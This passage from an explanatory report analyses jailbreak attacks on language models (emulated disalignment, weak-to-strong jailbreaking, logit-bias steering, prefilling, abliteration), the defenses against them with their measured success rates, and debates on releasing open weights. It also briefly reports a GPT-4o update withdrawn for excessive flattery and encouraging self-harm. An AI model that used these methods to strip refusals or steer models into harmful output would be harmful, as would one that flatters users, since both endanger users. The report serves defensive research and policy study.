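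If a service returns only text and accepts no logit bias, the attacker would have to estimate probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly. The attacker would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a token with a probability of 0.1% even once, and would have to repeat this for each position in the reply. Prefilling would still require far fewer queries on any service that lets customers write the start of the model's reply, as Anthropic's did at the time of Qi and colleagues' 2024 paper.

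These limits are less relevant to ED because it steers a base model, which a company that hosts only aligned models doesn't provide. An attacker could still use the hosted models' log-probabilities to steer an open-weight base model away from aligned behavior, but could already do this with open-weight aligned models.

### The defenses that Carlini and colleagues proposed

For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, from the hosted service's responses to queries. They also showed that customers can sometimes recover probabilities that a service doesn't display, even when it returns none, so restricting log-probabilities is a weaker defense than it appears.

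The simplest proposal is to remove the logit bias feature. This would also block the most direct way to steer a hosted model, but customers use the feature to keep output in a required format and to imitate fine-tuning. Imitating fine-tuning relies on the same arithmetic as weak-to-strong jailbreaking, so a provider can't easily allow one and forbid the other.

A milder version replaces the bias with a list of tokens that the model may not produce. This would stop the theft, but an attacker could list refusal words. Rachidy and colleagues tested an attack that lowered the scores of such words, and their results suggest that banning them could be effective when combined with a forced compliant opening.

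Carlini and colleagues also suggest refusing any query that uses both logit bias and log-probabilities, because their attack costs ten times as much when the two can't be combined. This would hinder weak-to-strong jailbreaking little, since it could work with the bias alone. They also propose adding noise to the logits, which would reduce output quality somewhat. Stealing parameters requires precise values, but a steering attack that multiplies the odds by several hundred can tolerate considerable error.

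Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt would probably also do little. Theft requires many queries about the same prompt, but a steering attack can send one query per token, each with a longer prompt than the last. A service could instead look for suspicious patterns across a customer's queries, but Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers have often evaded such detectors.

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the theft harder or more expensive. The paper says only that these changes are similar to the ones it proposes. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped returning log-probabilities for the text of a customer's prompt.

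### What OpenAI's models expose in late 2026

OpenAI offers log-probabilities only when a model answers without reasoning first. Under its developer guide *Using GPT-6*, customers must remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so they offer no log-probabilities. According to *Using GPT-5.2*, the same rule applied to GPT-5.2, while the original GPT-5 models returned an error in response to such requests. Google and Anthropic set their own rules, which cannot be inferred from OpenAI's.

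Access to log-probabilities with reasoning off has been unreliable. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one customer found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token but failed with a server error when asked for two or more alternatives, while GPT-5.1 handled up to five. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a different customer reported that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list when its output had to follow a fixed format. These failures look more like faults than a security policy, and OpenAI could fix them at any time.

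OpenAI's guides don't explain the rule. It also covers temperature and top-p, two decoding settings, so it may reflect the way OpenAI runs its reasoning models. Or it may be a security measure, since Carlini and colleagues warned that settings of this kind could leak information about the logits. The rule prevents the simplest version of weak-to-strong jailbreaking on models that always reason. But if customers can turn reasoning off, log-probabilities are available in that mode, where the model starts its reply immediately and the first few tokens matter most.

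Restricting log-probabilities also affects ordinary customers. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another forum thread, a developer had used them to judge how confident a model was in answers based on retrieved documents. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini meant giving up that check, and the developer asked for another way to score confidence.

Restricting log-probabilities also limits outside auditors. An auditor who sees only text can still test a hosted model by prefilling the start of its replies, if the service allows it, but can't repeat Qi and colleagues' token-by-token measurement of how far into a reply safety training affects the model's output.

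## Whether to release the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, none of the limits that a hosted service can impose apply. Zhou and colleagues, who introduced ED, call for reconsidering open access to language models, even aligned ones. They are responding to Meta, which argued when it released Llama 2 that open release, done safely, "will be a net benefit to society". In their view, aligning a model first doesn't make its release safe, because ED uses the aligned model to cause harm. Zhao and colleagues, who introduced weak-to-strong jailbreaking, argue instead that transparency will strengthen open models, because responsible researchers can fix only the weaknesses they know about.

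The two positions partly overlap, because Zhao and colleagues are mainly defending the publication of an attack, and Zhou and colleagues also published theirs, including the code. Transparency can improve the next model but not the copies that people have already downloaded.

### The case for withholding weights

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the old version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when the paper appeared. Users of an open-weight model can also switch off any filter that comes with it, and the developer can't see what they do.

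People already misuse open models. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, and report that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In a pilot test, Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails left in open-weight models that had undergone "abliteration", an edit to the weights that removes refusals, according to a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. License terms offer little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the license.

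These cases involve fine-tuned or edited models, not weak-to-strong jailbreaking or ED. Özcan and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They don't take this as evidence of safety, because capabilities are growing quickly and a developer who discovers a danger after release can't undo the release.

### The case for openness

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the benefits of releasing weights. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims and study a model's internal workings. Hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and communities can adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. Open weights also make it easier for small companies to compete. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, and Z.AI,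 a Chinese developer of open-weight models, which has a commercial interest in openness.

Research on the two attacks illustrates these benefits. Qi and colleagues could measure shallow alignment because Meta and Google had published both base and aligned models. Almost every defense discussed so far began as an experiment on open weights.

According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, concludes that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. A summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute, notes that the report also finds misuse of open-weight models harder to prevent and trace.

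### How much risk the two attacks add

Much of the policy debate concerns marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond what people could already do without them. The August 2026 version of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still describes this risk as unclear, citing a 2024 analysis by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. The same reasoning applies to a new attack on models that are already open. Someone who has the weights can already fine-tune away the refusals or use the base model directly, so the relevant measure is how much more harm the attack allows than those methods do.

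Emulated disalignment (ED) adds less to what an attacker can already do with the base model than its headline results suggest. Averaged over Zhou and colleagues' three collections and two classifiers, the Llama-2 base model under a malicious instruction gave harmful replies to 32% of harmful queries, and ED raised this to 46%. On harmless queries, ED raised the rate from 11% to 28%. This accounts for more than half of the increase in the overall average, but an attacker gains little from a harmful answer to a harmless question. Zhou and colleagues explain that harmless queries get harmful replies because the malicious instruction tends to produce some harmful words early in the reply, which the models then treat as part of a harmful request.

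Some of the increase doesn't require an aligned model. When Zhou and colleagues contrasted the Llama-2 base model with itself under a different instruction, the overall average rose from 21.3% to 28.0%. Using the aligned model brought the average to 37.0%.

Attackers can also simply fine-tune a model directly on harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues did this with the 13B Llama-2 model and reached an ASR of 93.7% on AdvBench, compared with 99.4% for weak-to-strong jailbreaking. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking avoids the cost of fine-tuning the large model, though the attacker still has to run it. This saving matters most for the biggest open models, where Tse and colleagues expect the cost of computing to confine misuse mainly to well-resourced groups.

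This reasoning favors openness only for models that are already available or that add little to what available models can do. It can't justify releasing a much more capable model, because the fact that its safeguards are easy to remove by other means is then another reason for caution.

### Policy and practice in 2026

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024), which advises the president on telecommunications, recommended monitoring open-weight models for risks without restricting those then available. It proposed that the government collect and evaluate evidence and act on it, while keeping the option to restrict certain classes of model later. President Biden had ordered the study in an executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

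The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, covers both open and closed models. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code emphasizes safeguards and documentation before open models are released because developers can't easily monitor them afterward.

In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues write that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, which would mark when a model is too dangerous to release openly. They argue that these thresholds should be stricter than those for hosted models, because safeguards can reduce some of the risk from a hosted model but not from an open one.

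Developers' testing falls well short of this. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Developers followed all four of the paper's proposed evaluation practices for only one family, and followed none for most families. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported fine-tuning it for harm before release to see what an attacker could achieve. For ED, a developer would also have to test the base and aligned models together, because testing each one separately would not show the full risk.

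A developer can release a model in stages, for example by offering it first to selected testers or through a hosted service. Özcan and colleagues want each step toward openness to depend on demonstrated safety. The early stages are reversible, so the developer can use them to test the model's safety before publishing the weights. Holding back the weights achieves less if a competitor releases a similar model, and a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

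### Releasing the aligned model without its base

A developer worried about ED could publish only the aligned model. Zhou and colleagues did not test this policy, but they combined base and aligned models from different families, which shows what an attacker could do with an older base model. All of these 7B models share the Llama-1 vocabulary. Vicuna and Llama-2-chat are the aligned versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2. Alpaca is a Llama-1 model trained to follow instructions but not to be safe, and Beaver is its aligned version. The table shows the rate of harmful replies, averaged across harmful and harmless queries.

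| Base model | Alone | With Vicuna | With Llama-2-chat | With Beaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 19.5% | 32.0% | 33.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama-2 | 21.3% | 41.3% | 42.2% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | 27.4% | 42.8% | 46.2% | 47.0% |

If Meta had released Llama-2-chat but kept the Llama-2 base model private, an attacker could still have paired Llama-2-chat with the Llama-1 base model and reached a rate of 33.5%, compared with 42.2% using the Llama-2 base model. With Alpaca in place of Llama-1, the rate would have been 46.2%, higher than with the model Meta had withheld. The attacker would not have needed Llama-2-chat either, since Alpaca and Beaver together reached 47.0%.

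Withholding the base model does keep attackers from using the knowledge in it. An attack that uses Llama-1 can draw only on the knowledge in Llama-1, however good the aligned model is. The table can't show how much this matters, because it counts harmful replies without measuring how useful they are, and Llama-1 and Llama-2 were released only a few months apart. The protection would be greater for a model well ahead of every open base model, and would shrink as other developers caught up.

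In August 2025, OpenAI released the aligned gpt-oss models without their base versions. *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that some people welcomed the release as a victory for transparency, while others feared it would speed up malicious use. Later that month, the researcher Jack Morris fine-tuned the smaller gpt-oss model on ordinary web text and published a version that continues text much as a base model does, though it doesn't recover the original base weights. There seems to be no published test of emulated disalignment on this version.

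Withholding the base model also does little against other attacks. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking doesn't need the base model, and Zhang and colleagues' harmful openings worked on gpt-oss even though its base model was private. Withholding it also hinders researchers, who need both the base model and the safety-trained model to measure how deep safety training goes. Some defenses, such as PACT, are built from the difference between the two.

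### Safeguards built into the weights

Another approach is to train a model so that its safeguards survive tampering. Casper and colleagues find that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning when other researchers test them, although their inventors often report that the methods withstand thousands. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

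*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two such safeguards against abliteration and against prefilling with one fixed, agreeable opening, neither of which involves fine-tuning. One safeguard, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model so that it still prefers refusals afterward. The other, SEAM, arranges the model's parameters so that learning harmful answers damages its general abilities. The table shows ASRs on AdvBench for an 8B Llama-3.1 model, along with its pre-attack accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

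| Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% | 97% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 47.4% |

Across all their models and benchmarks, Kuo and colleagues report that the attacks raised attack success rates on defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, although one defended model already had a rate of 29% on HarmBench with no attack. Abliteration caused most of the increase. Its rates favor the attacker because a request counted as answered if any of up to 96 edited versions of the model complied. But ten versions chosen in advance achieved, on average, 85% of the rate for the full set.

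TAR resisted best, but the model lost about 20 points on MMLU. How well TAR resisted is uncertain, because Kuo and colleagues report both 33% and 77% for what should be the same abliteration test on HarmBench.

Their own defense, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), simulates abliteration during training. It then applies gradient ascent, the method Zhao and colleagues tried, to make harmful answers less likely even after abliteration. On the 8B Llama model, ART reduced abliteration's ASR from 99% to 65% on the BeaverTails benchmark, but left the ASR of harmful fine-tuning at about 77%. Combining ART with TAR gave ASRs of 67% for abliteration and 43% for fine-tuning. On a 1B Gemma model, ART alone made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from 0%.

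Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, had better results against abliteration. To find what to remove, the attack compares a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and looks for the direction in which the two differ. INSEP trains the model to make this difference harder to find. Along that direction, it reduces

separability = (mean for harmful requests − mean for harmless requests)² / (sum of the two variances)

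If the two groups have means of 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, the separability is 8. Moving the means to 3.5 and 2.5 reduces it to 0.5, and the groups then overlap heavily. Other terms in the loss preserve the model's refusals and helpful answers. Another trains the model to refuse even after its answer has opened by agreeing, as in Qi and colleagues' recovery training.

A model can appear safe because it has stopped giving sensible answers. Brugere and colleagues therefore used a composite score that rewards low harm but penalizes incoherence, evasion, needless refusals and lost knowledge. Across five attacks on eight models with 1B to 14B parameters, INSEP averaged 0.799, the next-best defense 0.563, ART 0.556 and no defense 0.469. On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP reduced the average harm score from 0.801 to 0.052 under standard abliteration and from 0.101 to 0.022 under prefilling. One of the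 five attacks repeatedly adjusted where and how strongly it edited the defended model, but Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who also re-optimizes the direction on that model.

INSEP offers almost no protection against fine-tuning. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, a 1B Llama-3.2 model with INSEP had a harm score of 0.717, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model. None of the other six defenses did much better. This matters for weak-to-strong jailbreaking, which usually begins with fine-tuning a small model.

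None of these studies tested weak-to-strong jailbreaking or ED. Neither attack changes the target's weights, so making the target resistant to editing or fine-tuning doesn't block them directly. Making small models tamper-resistant could keep an attacker from getting the unsafe small model that weak-to-strong jailbreaking needs, but only if no unprotected small model were available, and earlier releases can't be recalled. ED would still steer an undefended base model.

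### Filtering the training data

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the pre-training text. Of the defenses considered so far, only this one changes the base model itself, so it could limit both attacks. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking and ED can make a model more likely to answer, but they can't extract knowledge it never learned.

Casper and colleagues review mixed evidence on filtering training data. In several experiments, filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, and some of these models resisted thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents. A filter that OpenAI researchers tested on gpt-oss was ineffective, so the details of the method seem to matter.

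Filtering works best when it removes an entire field of science or engineering. It works less well for niche topics and for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can easily pick up again. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) found a similar weakness in SafeLM, a 1.7B model with safety built into its pre-training. Combining malicious instructions with prefilling, or removing the model's refusal signal, still substantially increased its harmful replies.

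Filtering would therefore do little to prevent much of what ED produced in Zhou and colleagues' tests. One of the three query collections was about toxic conversation, which needs no specialist knowledge. Filtering is also hard to apply to computer security, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. And users can still supply the missing information. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or scientific paper.
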